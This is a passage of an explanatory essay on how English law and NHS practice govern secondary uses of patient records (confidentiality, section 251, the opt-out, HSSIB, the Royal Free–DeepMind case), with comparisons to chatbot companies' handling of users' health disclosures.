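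Some governments doubted that the change was worth making. In March, Latvia objected in comments to the Council of the EU that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. Latvia has a point, since the exception would not cover the email provider holding the same stray medical details. In June, in comments collected in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), Denmark found it "difficult to see any real simplification" for AI in what remained.

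A safety team that searches for self-harm could hardly ever rely on this exception. The explanatory text in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft, rules it out wherever sensitive data is "necessary for the purpose of the processing", as signs of suicidal intent are for such a team. The company must then rely on the existing conditions. The duty to delete would also keep the team from helping the woman, because staff who found her message would have to erase it.

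The June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), goes further. Its explanatory text excludes from the exception any sensitive data that an AI system acquires or receives while people are using it. If the final law keeps that wording, the exception would be of little use for conversation logs, even when a fraud detector comes across health data by accident. It would mainly help companies that train on text from the web.

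Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the amended AI Act lets companies deliberately use special category data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is "strictly necessary" and under strict safeguards. ztfr.eu lists the conditions in the proposal, which include pseudonymising the data, not passing it to others, and deleting it once the company has corrected the bias. A developer might use this rule to study whether its model gives worse drug advice to women than to men, but couldn't use it to find out whether one woman is in danger. A permission to look for users in danger, with similar limits and a duty to offer help, would suit safety review much better than an exception for data that nobody meant to collect.

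## How does the NHS get permission to use patient records beyond care?

If the woman in Leeds had confided in her GP instead, the practice could have satisfied the GDPR by relying on its public task and the health care condition. But it would also have had to obey the duty of confidentiality, the judge-made rule in English law that anyone who receives information in confidence needs a justification to use or disclose it.

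A court deciding a confidentiality case considers whether the information was private, whether the recipient knew or should have known it was confidential, and whether the recipient then used or disclosed it without authority. It doesn't look for a lawful basis or a privacy notice. Doctors also generally still owe confidentiality to patients who have died, whereas the GDPR protects only living people.

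NHS bodies must satisfy both data protection law and the duty of confidentiality. A hospital that gives a university patients' names and diagnoses for a study may have a lawful basis and meet the research condition in Article 9, but it still breaches confidentiality if the patients never agreed and nothing else justifies the disclosure. Section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 allows confidentiality to be set aside, but the UK Caldicott Guardian Council's *Other key legislation* points out that everyone involved must still comply with data protection law. A university with section 251 approval would still break data protection law if it left the records on an unprotected laptop.

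### Direct care and implied consent

Direct care covers an identified patient's diagnosis, treatment and referral, and also some of the checks a clinical team makes on its own work.

A patient rarely signs anything when her GP refers her to a specialist and sends her notes along. The law treats her as having given implied consent, because she asked for help and would expect the specialist to know her history. The National Data Guardian, an independent adviser who speaks for patients on the use of health data, describes this consent as "understood as part of seeking care".

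Implied consent satisfies the duty of confidentiality but would not count as consent under the GDPR, which requires a clear affirmative act. The GP doesn't need GDPR consent, because the practice relies on its public task. People often confuse the two kinds of consent, and a hospital that doesn't need consent under one law may wrongly conclude that it doesn't need it under the other.

Implied consent covers only uses of her records that a patient would reasonably expect. She expects a specialist who treats her to read her notes, but not a drug company. London's Royal Free hospital misjudged this limit when it gave records to the AI company DeepMind. An explicit refusal also overrides implied consent, so if she asks her GP not to tell the specialist about her depression, the GP should normally respect that.

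### The Caldicott Principles

In 1997 a committee chaired by the psychiatrist Fiona Caldicott drew up rules for handling patient information, and later reviews added to them. There are now eight:

1. Justify every purpose for using confidential information.
2. Use it only when necessary.
3. Use the minimum necessary.
4. Give access only to people who need it.
5. Make sure those people understand their responsibilities.
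6. Comply with the law.
7. Treat sharing information for a patient's care as being as important as protecting her confidentiality.
8. Inform patients how their information is used.

Each NHS organisation has a Caldicott Guardian, a senior person who applies these principles to difficult requests. Following the principles does not replace the need for permission. A use can be necessary, minimal and well explained, and still breach confidentiality if nobody had the authority to allow it.

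The seventh principle dates from 2013, when Caldicott's second review found that staff were sometimes too afraid of breaking the rules to share information when patients needed them to. A chatbot company that adopted only the other seven might protect the woman's privacy but leave her without help.

### Four routes to secondary use

#### Explicit consent

A patient can agree to a particular secondary use, for example by signing a form that lets a research team read her notes. This is the most direct way to respect her wishes, and it works well for clinical trials, where researchers meet every participant anyway. It works badly for a study of a million old records, because many of the patients will have moved or died.

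#### Effective anonymisation

If nobody can identify the patients, using the data doesn't breach confidentiality. The leading case is *R v Department of Health, ex parte Source Informatics*. Source Informatics, a data company, wanted to pay GPs and pharmacists for details of what each doctor prescribed, with the patients' names removed, and sell the information to drug companies. The Department of Health advised the NHS that this would breach confidentiality. The company challenged the advice, and in 1999 the Court of Appeal ruled in its favour. The court reasoned that the duty existed to protect patients' privacy, and that a pharmacist who concealed their identities was not treating them unfairly. The patients' lack of consent and the company's profit made no difference.

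The ruling favours companies, but it depends on effective anonymisation, which is much easier to achieve for prescriptions than for a GP's free-text notes or a chat log.

It also matters who removes the names. In *Source Informatics* the pharmacists, who already had the prescriptions, removed them. If an outside company has to see the names to remove them, the patients' information has already been disclosed to it. For this reason, *Common law duty of confidentiality*, from the regional NHS body Mid and South Essex ICS, lists anonymising information among the activities that section 251 can support.

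#### Statutory direction

Parliament has overridden confidentiality for national data collections. Under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, the Secretary of State for Health and Social Care can direct NHS England, the body that runs the health service nationally, to set up an information system. NHS England can then require hospitals and GP practices to supply the data. The government uses this route to monitor waiting times, for example. A hospital that complies doesn't breach confidentiality, because it has a legal duty to hand over the information.

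In April 2026 the health minister Zubir Ahmed told Parliament that the government publishes all of these directions (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2026). Publication is a useful check, but individual patients have little say. They can complain to their MP about a direction they dislike, but this is a slow way to protect their records.

#### Overriding public interest

A doctor may disclose confidential information if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in keeping it secret. In *W v Egdell*, the patient, W, was in a secure hospital after killing five people. His lawyers asked a psychiatrist, Dr Egdell, for a report to support his application to move towards release. Egdell instead found that W had a long-standing interest in home-made bombs and might still be dangerous. The lawyers withdrew the application and kept the report to themselves. Egdell feared that others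 would later decide on W's release without knowing about the report, so he sent a copy to the hospital, and the Home Office received one too.

W sued and lost in the Court of Appeal in 1989. The judges accepted that Egdell owed W a duty of confidence and could not have sold the story to a newspaper, but held that a real risk to the public justified telling the authorities responsible for W's detention.

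The danger from W was real but not imminent, since W was locked up. The test in *Egdell* is therefore less demanding than the "imminent and credible risk" that OpenAI reportedly required before it would refer a user to the police. But the case only permits a doctor to disclose and doesn't require it. It also concerned one known patient whom an expert had examined, so it would be a poor justification for searching everyone's records for possible killers.

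### How a section 251 application works

Section 251 approval is the usual route when researchers or planners need identifiable records and can't ask the patients. Section 251 of the *National Health Service Act 2006* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that allow people to use confidential patient information for medical purposes without breaching confidentiality. Those purposes include preventive medicine, diagnosis, research, treatment and the management of health and social care services. The regulations date from 2002, when the same power was in an earlier act that the 2006 Act replaced.

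Suppose a university wants to know how often patients who take two particular drugs together are admitted to hospital. GP records show who takes the drugs, and hospital records show who was admitted. To match the two sets, someone needs each patient's NHS number and date of birth.

#### The purpose and the alternatives

The university must first show that it has a medical purpose, which is easy here. It then has to explain why it needs identifiable data and why it can't ask for consent. Under the Act, regulations may not require the use of confidential information if there is another reasonably practicable way to achieve the purpose, considering cost and the available technology. The university could argue that anonymised records can't be matched, and that seeking consent would mean contacting several hundred thousand people, some of whom have died. Those who became seriously ill might also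 be the least likely to reply, which would lead the study to underestimate the danger.

The reference to technology means the answer can change. An argument that succeeded five years ago may fail today if someone has since invented a cheap way to match records without revealing who the patients are.

#### The paperwork

The Health Research Authority's *Guidance for CAG applicants* lists the documents the university must send, including a protocol, a written recommendation from its Caldicott Guardian or an equivalent person, and a diagram of every movement of data between organisations. For each movement, the diagram shows the identifying details in the data and the legal basis for sending it.

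The permission covers specified transfers of data, not the whole project. In the authority's example, one organisation sends another the NHS numbers and birth dates of patients seen between 2015 and 2022. The applicant needs permission for that transfer, but not for the anonymised results that come back or for data from later patients who will give consent. Organisations that access the records must also pass an NHS security assessment.

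#### The Confidentiality Advisory Group

The Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG), an independent body, examines the application. It advises the Health Research Authority, which decides on research applications, and the Secretary of State, who decides on all others. Before 2013 a different committee did this work.

CAG also expects evidence that the university has discussed the study with patients or members of the public, and asked whether they find it acceptable to use the records without consent. The few people consulted can't consent on behalf of everyone else, even if they support the study, but they may notice a problem the researchers overlooked.

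CAG can support an application, ask for more information, defer it because it contains too little to judge, or advise rejection. Support often comes with conditions. The *March 2025 Sub Committee CAG minutes* (2025) record that the group supported a data resource that had funding from Cancer Research UK's Oxford centre, but wanted to approve a full communications plan before any confidential information moved.

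#### Telling patients and letting them refuse

The university must tell patients about the study even though it doesn't need their consent. It might use posters in clinics, letters, local newspapers or charities, and a national study needs much wider publicity than one at a single hospital. The Health Research Authority doesn't accept a GDPR privacy notice as adequate notification, though applicants may provide one as well. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rely on privacy policies to tell users about monitoring, which would probably not meet this standard.

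Patients must also be able to refuse. CAG expects the university to respect the national data opt-out, which covers research and planning generally, and to offer a separate opt-out for this study. A patient who is happy to help cancer research but objects to a study of psychiatric drugs can then opt out of only the psychiatric study.

#### Annual review and an end date

Support lasts only as long as the project stays within what CAG examined. The university has to report every 12 months, and may need to seek an amendment if its plans change. It should also plan how to stop needing identifiable data. In this example, it could delete the NHS numbers once it has matched the records, and keep a version that doesn't identify anyone. *Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG)*, guidance from the online system for research applications (IRAS), says the university should then tell the advisers as soon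 as possible and file a closure report.

The Act also requires the Secretary of State to review annually any regulations that compel the use of confidential information. If the same purpose can now be achieved without them, the Secretary of State must change or revoke them.

Section 251 support allows organisations to supply the data without breaching confidentiality law, but it doesn't require them to. A GP practice that distrusts the university can still refuse.

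Some patients would object that a committee has no right to waive confidentiality for them. The objection is serious because confidentiality matters most when a person would have said no. The best reply is that studies based only on consent can miss the people who were harmed, and that section 251 at least lets patients opt out. This reply is convincing only if patients hear about the study in time to opt out.

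### Deciding the care of particular patients

It is safest to assume that a project aimed mainly at deciding how to treat particular patients can't get section 251 approval. Under section 251(6), regulations may not require the use of confidential patient information "solely or principally" to determine the care and treatment of particular individuals. Read literally, this restricts only regulations that compel someone to use the data, whereas CAG's support permits its use without requiring it. But CAG applies the rule about practicable alternatives, which has the same wording, to ordinary applications.

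The restriction makes sense because such decisions belong to direct care, where a clinician can normally talk to the patient. Without it, a hospital could use section 251 to obtain records that a patient had asked her doctor not to share. The restriction applies only when records are used "principally" for such decisions, so researchers whose study mainly counts dangerous prescriptions could probably warn a GP about a patient they found to be at risk.

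An equivalent of section 251 for chatbot companies would suit researchers who wanted to count wrong drug advice across all the logs, but not the employee who reads the Leeds chat to decide whether the woman needs help that evening. In the NHS, the people treating her would read her records for that purpose under implied consent, but a chatbot company has nobody treating her.

### How many applications, and how long they take

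CAG's workload is small and steady. The Health Research Authority's *Confidentiality Advisory Group* page records 130 applications with a final outcome in 2025, and between 116 and 141 in each of the seven years before. These totals include all outcomes, so you can't tell from them how many applications succeeded. They also depend on how the NHS divides its work, since one national application became 26 local ones in 2023.

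Applications that raise familiar issues can take a shorter "precedent set" route, which has a target of 30 days, compared with 60 for a full review. In the last three months of 2025, full reviews took a median of 26 days for research applications and 21 for non-research ones, while precedent set reviews took 23 and 19. Full reviews of research had taken a median of 45 days in 2019 and 2020, according to the Health Research Authority's *Median number of days taken to receive a final outcome*.

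A wait of a few weeks is reasonable for a study that will run for years, but far too long in an emergency. The 2002 regulations partly solve this by giving standing permission for some work on infectious diseases, so health officials don't have to apply to CAG during an outbreak.

### The national data opt-out

Since 25 May 2018, patients in England have been able to refuse the use of their confidential information for research and planning. They can do this in the NHS App, online, by phone or on paper. NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* explains that the system records the choice against the patient's NHS number, and that the choice stays in force, even after death, unless the patient has changed it. The opt-out applies to only some of the routes by which the NHS gets permission to use records beyond care.

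| Route | Who decides | Does the national opt-out apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | The patient | No, because she has agreed to this particular use |
| Effective anonymisation | The organisation that holds the records | No |
| Statutory direction | The Secretary of State | Generally not, where the law requires a hospital or GP practice to supply the data |
| Overriding public interest | The clinician or organisation, and a court if someone sues | No |
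| Section 251 approval | The Health Research Authority or the Secretary of State, on CAG's advice | Yes, with rare exceptions |

The UK Health Security Agency, which deals with infectious diseases and other public health threats, interprets confidential information broadly when it applies the opt-out. Under its *Approval standards and guidelines*, a list of names and addresses counts as confidential patient information if the request relies on the 2002 regulations, even if the list contains no medical facts. This is sensible, since a list of people to contact about HIV treatment suggests that they have HIV even if it doesn't mention a diagnosis.

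On 31 May 2026, 5.62% of patients had opted out, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. In the same organisation's survey of 1,279 UK adults that month, 27% thought they had opted out, and another 36% didn't know they could. The survey covered the whole UK and the opt-out exists only in England, but the gap is so wide that most of the 27% are probably mistaken. Because so many people misunderstand the opt-out, the fact that a patient hasn't used it is weak evidence that they agree to their records being used beyond care.

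In a letter of 21 August, the health minister James Frith told MPs that in four months about 60,000 more people had opted out of having their records used beyond care (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). Frith linked the increase to media interest in Palantir, the American company that supplies the NHS's Federated Data Platform, which brings together data from different parts of the health service. The increase is about 0.1% of the population, far smaller than the jump in 2021 over a plan to collect GP records.

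But opting out may not achieve what these patients want. In the April answer to Parliament, Ahmed said that the opt-out did not then apply to the platform. The National Data Guardian explained that the NHS was using the platform only to support care. Someone who opted out that month because of Palantir would have withdrawn her record from medical research without keeping it off Palantir's software.

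### Getting the data, and the public register

A university with section 251 support still has to persuade the organisation that holds the records to provide them. For national datasets, that is usually NHS England. It requires applicants to explain what they want the data for, which law allows them to use it, how they will protect it and how the work will benefit health or care. It can't release data for purely commercial purposes, so an insurer couldn't obtain records to set its premiums. If NHS England agrees, it signs a contract that limits what the data can be used for and for how long. It increasingly provides access inside a secure data environment instead of sending a copy.

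The Advisory Group for Data (AGD) examines some requests to use patient records beyond care. NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2026) record a discussion on 4 June about letting applicants reuse evidence of public involvement that they had already prepared for the Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG) or an ethics committee. Applicants who don't need review by either body would have to show separately that they had consulted patients and the public. Reusing evidence should reduce duplicated work, though a second reviewer who relies on the first one's documents is less likely to find something new.

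NHS England also publishes a register of data uses that shows which organisations receive data, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether patients' opt-outs apply. The Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG) publishes its minutes and a register of supported applications. A patient can't look up her own name in either register, but a journalist or campaigner can find out that a particular company received hospital data and ask why. Anthropic's transparency figures on bans and appeals don't allow this kind of scrutiny, because they cover actions the company took on accounts and don't list the research projects that used people's chats.

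### What happens if NHS England disappears

NHS England still holds these powers, but the government plans to abolish it. The Health Bill, introduced in May 2026, would transfer NHS England's data functions to the Secretary of State, and staff of the Department of Health and Social Care would carry them out. The bill was not yet law in mid-November, when UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026) page showed it in the House of Lords.

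An earlier reorganisation shows that such changes can interrupt a lawful use of data. In April 2013 the government abolished primary care trusts, the local bodies that paid for NHS services. The trusts had received patient data under a section 251 exemption, and abolishing them removed the legal basis for sending it. Digital Health's *Section 251 extension granted* (2013) reported that NHS England got temporary approval, described as three months' "breathing space", for patient information to go to the trusts' successors.

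This time the government has planned for the transfer. In its *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet on data functions, the Department of Health and Social Care promises to keep the strict rules on access and security. But the bill would drop NHS England's duties to report each year on how well it performs its data functions and to assess the quality of the data it collects. The department argues that Parliament can question the Secretary of State directly, but this is a weaker check because MPs need to know what to ask. The Secretary of State would also run the national databases and decide, on CAG's advice, whether to approve applications to use confidential records for planning.

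The bill would create a single patient record combining information from GPs, hospitals and social care. It adds no new legal route to secondary uses, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet on that record. Researchers would still need consent, section 251 approval or another existing basis.

Combining the records would still make them much more useful to anyone who met those conditions, and Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?* warns that the public will lose trust if the safeguards on sharing data with researchers are inadequate. The campaign group medConfidential wants the law to go further, and its *Health Bill* (2026) briefing proposes an amendment that would let patients refuse the use of some or all of their information in the new record. If that right covered care as well as research, an emergency doctor might not know about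 a dangerous allergy. A statutory right to refuse only uses beyond care would avoid that risk, and would be harder for a future minister to remove than the present opt-out.

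## How does the NHS examine records when care has gone wrong?

Suppose the woman in Leeds had asked a hospital pharmacist about her two medicines, received the same wrong answer, taken both and collapsed. Some of the people trying to find out why would want to see her record. The pharmacy team could usually open it without asking her. People less directly involved in her care would more often need her consent, a statute that allows access, or a version of the record that doesn't identify her.

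| Who examines the case | What they see | What allows it |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy team, in a clinical audit | Her record, if anonymised data won't do | Implied consent, unless she objects |
| The hospital's investigators | Her record and staff's accounts | Implied consent if they belong to or support her care team; otherwise usually her agreement |
| NHS England, through national event reporting | A description of the event | Staff should leave out anything that identifies her |
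| The medicines regulator | A report of the suspected reaction | The report doesn't need her name |
| A national confidential enquiry | Her notes or detailed extracts | Section 251 approval |
| The national investigations body | Whatever it needs, including her record | Its own statutory powers |

### Checking one's own care

A clinical audit compares the care patients received with a standard. The pharmacy team might go through the records of last year's patients on one of the drugs and count how many had been warned by staff about the other.

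The General Medical Council (GMC), the doctors' regulator, requires all practising doctors to take part in audits. Under its guidance *Confidentiality*, the team that gave the care can rely on implied consent to use identifiable records for an audit if using anonymised ones isn't practicable. Patients must be able to find out easily about the audit and their right to object. If a patient objects, the doctor should explain why the audit needs their information and, if they still refuse, remove them from it where practicable.

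Implied consent also covers people who support the team. In the GMC's *Disclosure for local clinical audit*, a doctor brings in a nurse on a short contract to do the audit. The doctor concludes that this is acceptable because the nurse will be supporting patient care, belongs to a regulated profession and has a confidentiality clause in the contract. If the audit is done by people who are neither on the team nor supporting it, they should get anonymised data unless the doctor has explicit consent or another legal basis for the disclosure.

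Official bodies describe this limit slightly differently. NHS England refers to audit by staff who were involved in the patient's care, whereas the UK Health Security Agency refers to audit by the healthcare provider, which could include a colleague from another department. An audit by a hospital's central audit office would probably fit the agency's and the GMC's wording, but not NHS England's if read literally.

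Staff may also want to know how a single patient fared. For example, a paramedic who took someone to hospital might wonder whether the first diagnosis was right. The National Data Guardian (2025) accepts that regulated professionals can rely on implied consent to look this up if they can't reflect properly on their work without doing so. They should see only the relevant part of the record, usually within six months, and it is good practice to note in the record why they opened it. This permission covers the paramedic's own learning but not "organisational or system learning", so an ambulance service couldn't use it to study a thousand patients.

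### When the hospital investigates

NHS England's Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, introduced in 2022, tells hospitals how to respond when care harms a patient or could have done. The previous framework required a formal investigation of every serious incident. Hospitals can now choose a lighter response, such as a team discussion, for many incidents and spend more time on those they could learn most from. They must still fully investigate some events, including deaths that were probably due to problems in care.

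Investigators examine the records to find out how the mistake became possible, not whom to punish. In the pharmacist's case, they might find that the computer had shown a warning about the two drugs, but staff dismissed all its warnings because there were so many.

The investigator's right to open the woman's record is less clear than the pharmacist's. The standard NHS definition of direct care includes "the management of untoward or adverse incidents", but only when it is done by professionals who have a legitimate relationship with the patient and by their team. An investigator from head office may not belong to that team. For incident reporting, the GMC advises asking for consent unless the law requires the information or asking isn't appropriate or practicable. Asking would be sensible here anyway, because the woman may remember parts of the conversation that the pharmacist didn't write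 down.

### The duty to tell the patient

The hospital would have to tell her about the mistake even if she hadn't noticed it. Doctors' professional duty of candour requires them to tell a patient when something has gone wrong and explain the likely effects. If the patient has died, doctors may speak to those close to her, but should respect any request she made to keep her condition from them.

When an incident causes harm above a set threshold, a healthcare organisation has a separate legal duty to tell the patient what it knows, apologise, and later report what its enquiries found. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), the regulator that inspects hospitals, enforces this duty. Under the *Being open policy* of RDaSH, an NHS trust, the chief nurse is responsible for applying the duty to incidents, complaints and legal claims.

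The legal duty doesn't cover every error. If the pharmacist had corrected the advice before the woman took anything, the hospital might not have had to tell her. Data protection law has no comparable duty for wrong advice. It requires a chatbot company to tell users about some security breaches, but not to tell them when it reads their chats and finds that its model gave dangerous answers.

### Reports that leave the hospital

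NHS staff record incidents and near misses in a national database, Learn from Patient Safety Events. NHS England uses it to look for problems that no single hospital would recognise, such as staff in ten places mixing up the same two drugs. Staff should leave out patients' names, but they describe events in their own words and can include a name by mistake, much as happened with the brother's name in the Leeds chat. The Health Bill would transfer NHS England's patient safety duties to the Secretary of State, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's May fact sheet.

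Anyone can report a suspected side effect or a faulty device to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency through its Yellow Card scheme. The woman or her GP could do this. The agency might learn from many such reports that the two drugs are dangerous together, but it wouldn't necessarily learn that a pharmacist had called the combination safe.

For some deaths and serious complications, independent specialists examine individual cases from across the country. Doctors call these studies national confidential enquiries, though they are now officially named clinical outcome review programmes. One examines suicides by people who had recently been in contact with mental health services. The specialists never treated these patients and can't get consent from those who have died, so an enquiry that needs identifiable records applies for section 251 approval. Its reports don't name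 patients or staff.

National projects can sometimes work without identifiable records. Some national audits ask hospital staff to read their own patients' notes and send in anonymised answers to fixed questions. This protects patients' privacy better, but staff can only answer the questions the organisers thought to ask, and they may judge their colleagues leniently.

### What the notes showed in Shrewsbury

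A review of maternity care at Shrewsbury and Telford Hospital NHS Trust shows why investigators sometimes need the clinical notes themselves. The midwife Donna Ockenden led the review and published its final report in 2022. Her team examined 1,592 incidents involving 1,486 families. Most of the incidents occurred between 2000 and 2019.

For years the trust performed caesareans less often than the average English trust, and people inside and outside it took this as a sign of good care. But in some of these families' notes, reviewers found labours that staff had allowed to continue despite signs that the baby was in trouble, when an earlier caesarean might have prevented death or injury. A low caesarean rate can mean that women didn't need the operation or that they needed it and didn't get it, and the rate alone doesn't show which. The review concluded that 201 babies might or would have survived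 with better care.

The case review couldn't show how often the trust's care failed overall. Many families were in it because they already suspected that something had gone wrong, so measuring the overall failure rate requires statistics. The notes were also incomplete in places, and families' accounts filled some of the gaps.

### A body that can demand records

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates incidents in England that may have implications for patient safety. It has had statutory powers since October 2023 under the *Health and Care Act 2022*, and can see the woman's record without her consent or the hospital's cooperation. It is not allowed to assess blame or legal liability.

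An HSSIB investigator can enter a hospital, copy documents and seize equipment. The investigator can also send anyone a notice requiring them to answer questions or hand over documents, including medical records. Ignoring the notice without a reasonable excuse is an offence, but people may withhold anything that might incriminate them, is legally privileged, or would put a patient at risk if handed over. A hospital that complies doesn't breach its duty of confidentiality, but data protection law still applies.

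HSSIB must publish a report on each investigation it completes, and can't name witnesses or anyone involved in the incident without their consent. If it recommends that a software company redesign the pharmacy's warnings, the company must reply in writing with the action it proposes to take. The Act doesn't compel the company to carry out the recommendation.

#### Who else can see the evidence

Information that the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) holds about an incident for its investigations is "protected material" unless it is already lawfully public. HSSIB's staff commit an offence if they knowingly disclose it without authority, and other public bodies generally can't use their own powers to demand it. Courts, employment tribunals and professional regulators can't normally accept HSSIB's reports as evidence.

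HSSIB may include protected material in a report if the benefit to patient safety outweighs the risk of discouraging witnesses. Schedule 14 to the Act lists the main other exceptions:

- HSSIB can share material when an investigation requires it, for example by showing a draft report to someone it criticises.
- It can disclose material to help investigate or prosecute offences under the Act, such as lying to an investigator.
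- It can warn someone who is able to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients or the public, but can tell them only what they need to know.
- The High Court can order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations and to patient safety.

The third exception would apply if HSSIB learned that the pharmacist was still telling patients to combine the two drugs. HSSIB could then alert the hospital without waiting for its report.

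According to MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body*, the government originally wanted to give coroners access to the protected material too, and the MDU, which defends doctors in legal disputes, campaigned to improve the protection. The final Act gives coroners no special access, so they must apply to the High Court for the material.

### Does the secrecy help patients?

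The UK government's *HSSIB safe space fact sheet* calls this protection a "safe space" and compares it to the rules for investigating air and marine accidents. The pharmacist might admit that she stopped reading the computer's warnings months ago, but probably not if the hospital could use the admission to dismiss her. HSSIB says in *Sharing information* that staff have told it about poor team culture and about raising concerns that nobody listened to, which they might not want to tell their employer. The GMC supported the idea of a safe space in 2019, according to the UK government's *Health and Care Bill* fact sheet.

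Lawyers for injured patients object that the same secrecy can hide negligence. In Hodge Jones & Allen's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, a solicitor describes a client who used data protection law to request documents from HSSIB's predecessor. The solicitor thought she had an arguable case until the 2022 Act imposed a "cloak of secrecy" that denied access even to the patient. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) warned before the Act passed that some people with good claims might never discover them, and that going to the High Court would add delay and cost. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), which investigates complaints the NHS hasn't resolved, also raised with MPs the ban on its own access.

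HSSIB replies that its work doesn't replace a local investigation or a lawsuit. Other investigators can interview the same staff and use their own powers to obtain the same patient notes. HSSIB also checks that the hospital has met its duty of candour to the people it harmed. The woman could still sue the hospital and ask it for her record.

This is a good answer for her notes, because HSSIB's copy contains nothing that isn't in the hospital's original. It is weaker for interviews, because if the pharmacist told only HSSIB that managers had ignored her complaints about the software, the woman's lawyer might never know to ask about them.

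It is also hard to tell how much more staff reveal because of the protection, since nobody can count what they would otherwise have withheld. England's national maternity investigations began without it, as a speaker pointed out in the debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review*, and they have still produced many reports. Frightened staff may have left things out, but the reports show that useful investigation is possible without the full protection.

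On balance, the case for protecting interviews is strong, especially when the law compels people to give them. It is much weaker for records, because staff wrote them before the investigation began. The same distinction would apply to an AI developer. Its engineers might speak more freely in private, but its conversation logs would already exist when an investigation began.

### The merger that didn't happen

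HSSIB is still a separate body, although the government tried for much of 2026 to abolish it. In 2025, Penny Dash's review of patient safety recommended that the CQC take over HSSIB's work, and the Health Bill originally provided for this.

The main objection was that the CQC can punish hospitals, so staff might not trust an investigator who worked for it. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reports that patient safety managers doubted the safe space would last, even though the bill kept it. The GPs' magazine Pulse reported that the CQC itself had raised the conflict of interest in written evidence to MPs. In the committee debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59*, the Labour MP Peter Prinsley argued that the real question was whether the change would make patients safer, not how safe staff felt coming forward.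 These questions are hard to separate if frightened staff keep quiet about dangers to patients.

The government dropped the transfer in October, and the bill now preserves HSSIB's current legal status, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's updated fact sheet. HSSIB was still publishing under its own name on 26 November, when it responded to a national survey of maternity patients (Taylor, *HSSIB responds as CQC maternity survey highlights progress and concerns*, 2026).

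## What happened when NHS data was used beyond its accepted purpose?

In 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust in London, used patient records to check the safety of a product that hadn't yet helped to treat anyone. Hospital audits and investigations, by contrast, review care that patients have already received. The trust relied on the permission that covers using records to treat patients, but the National Data Guardian and the Information Commissioner both concluded that this permission didn't apply.

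### Testing a kidney app on 1.6 million patients

DeepMind, Google's AI company, built an app called Streams to warn doctors and nurses about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Patients can die of it if nobody acts on their blood tests in time. Streams checked each new result with a formula the NHS had already made standard, and sent any alert to a clinician's phone with the patient's history. According to Royal Free London, the app used no artificial intelligence.

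According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, the trust signed an agreement with Google in September 2015, and DeepMind began processing the records for safety testing that November. It received about 1.6 million partial records of identifiable patients who had come to the trust for treatment in the previous five years. Most of them had never had acute kidney injury. The public did not learn how much data DeepMind had until New Scientist reported it in April 2016.

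The trust shared so many records because Streams compared a patient's new results with earlier ones, and a hospital can't predict which former patients will come back. A working version of the app might therefore need a great many records, but that doesn't explain why a test needed all of them.

### Why testing wasn't direct care

The trust told Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, that the whole project was direct care and that patients had therefore given implied consent. Her letter to the trust's medical director records this position (National Data Guardian, 2016).

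The trust's best argument was that, for safety, a hospital should check that an app shows the right results for the right patient before relying on it. Invented records may lack the gaps and oddities of real ones, so a test that used only invented records could miss a dangerous fault. The trust also pointed out that NHS organisations routinely use real patient data to check new systems before switching them on.

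Caldicott accepted that testing Streams was important, but she didn't consider it direct care. In the National Data Guardian's *The Royal Free Hospital’s sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), a letter to the Information Commissioner that October, she noted that the trust itself had described only small-scale testing of a prototype. No clinician had yet used Streams to provide direct care, so implied consent for direct care couldn't justify sharing the data. She considered suggesting that the trust take the records back.

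By December she had made this a general rule. She wrote in the National Data Guardian's *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016) that developing new technology "cannot be regarded as direct care", even if clinicians will eventually use it to treat patients. She didn't believe patients would reasonably have expected their data to be used this way.

Julian Huppert, one of the unpaid independent reviewers DeepMind had appointed, thought the definition of direct care left an "unhelpful grey area". He suggested a third category for cases like Streams, between direct care and other uses, with stricter requirements such as access logs and telling patients. Caldicott replied in *Request for information* (2016) that her latest review had found no need to revisit the definition. Huppert's category would have described the testing more accurately than "direct care" did.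 But under the existing rules, the trust could have tested the app on far fewer records, removed patients' identities where the test allowed, and explored section 251 approval for the rest.

### What the Information Commissioner found

On 3 July 2017 the ICO ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998, the law before the GDPR. ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) criticised the trust for not telling patients enough about the test and concluded that patients would not reasonably have expected their records to be used for it. A patient who had been to A&E four years earlier had no reason to think that a technology company would receive their record to test an app, so they couldn't object.

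The ICO wasn't persuaded that the test needed 1.6 million records. It also criticised the contract for not ensuring that DeepMind would process as little data as possible. The trust assessed the risks to patients' privacy only after DeepMind had the data, according to the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*.

The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking to:

- establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials;
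- set out how it would respect its duty of confidence in future trials;
- complete a privacy impact assessment that included steps to keep patients informed;
- commission an audit of the trial and share the results with the ICO.

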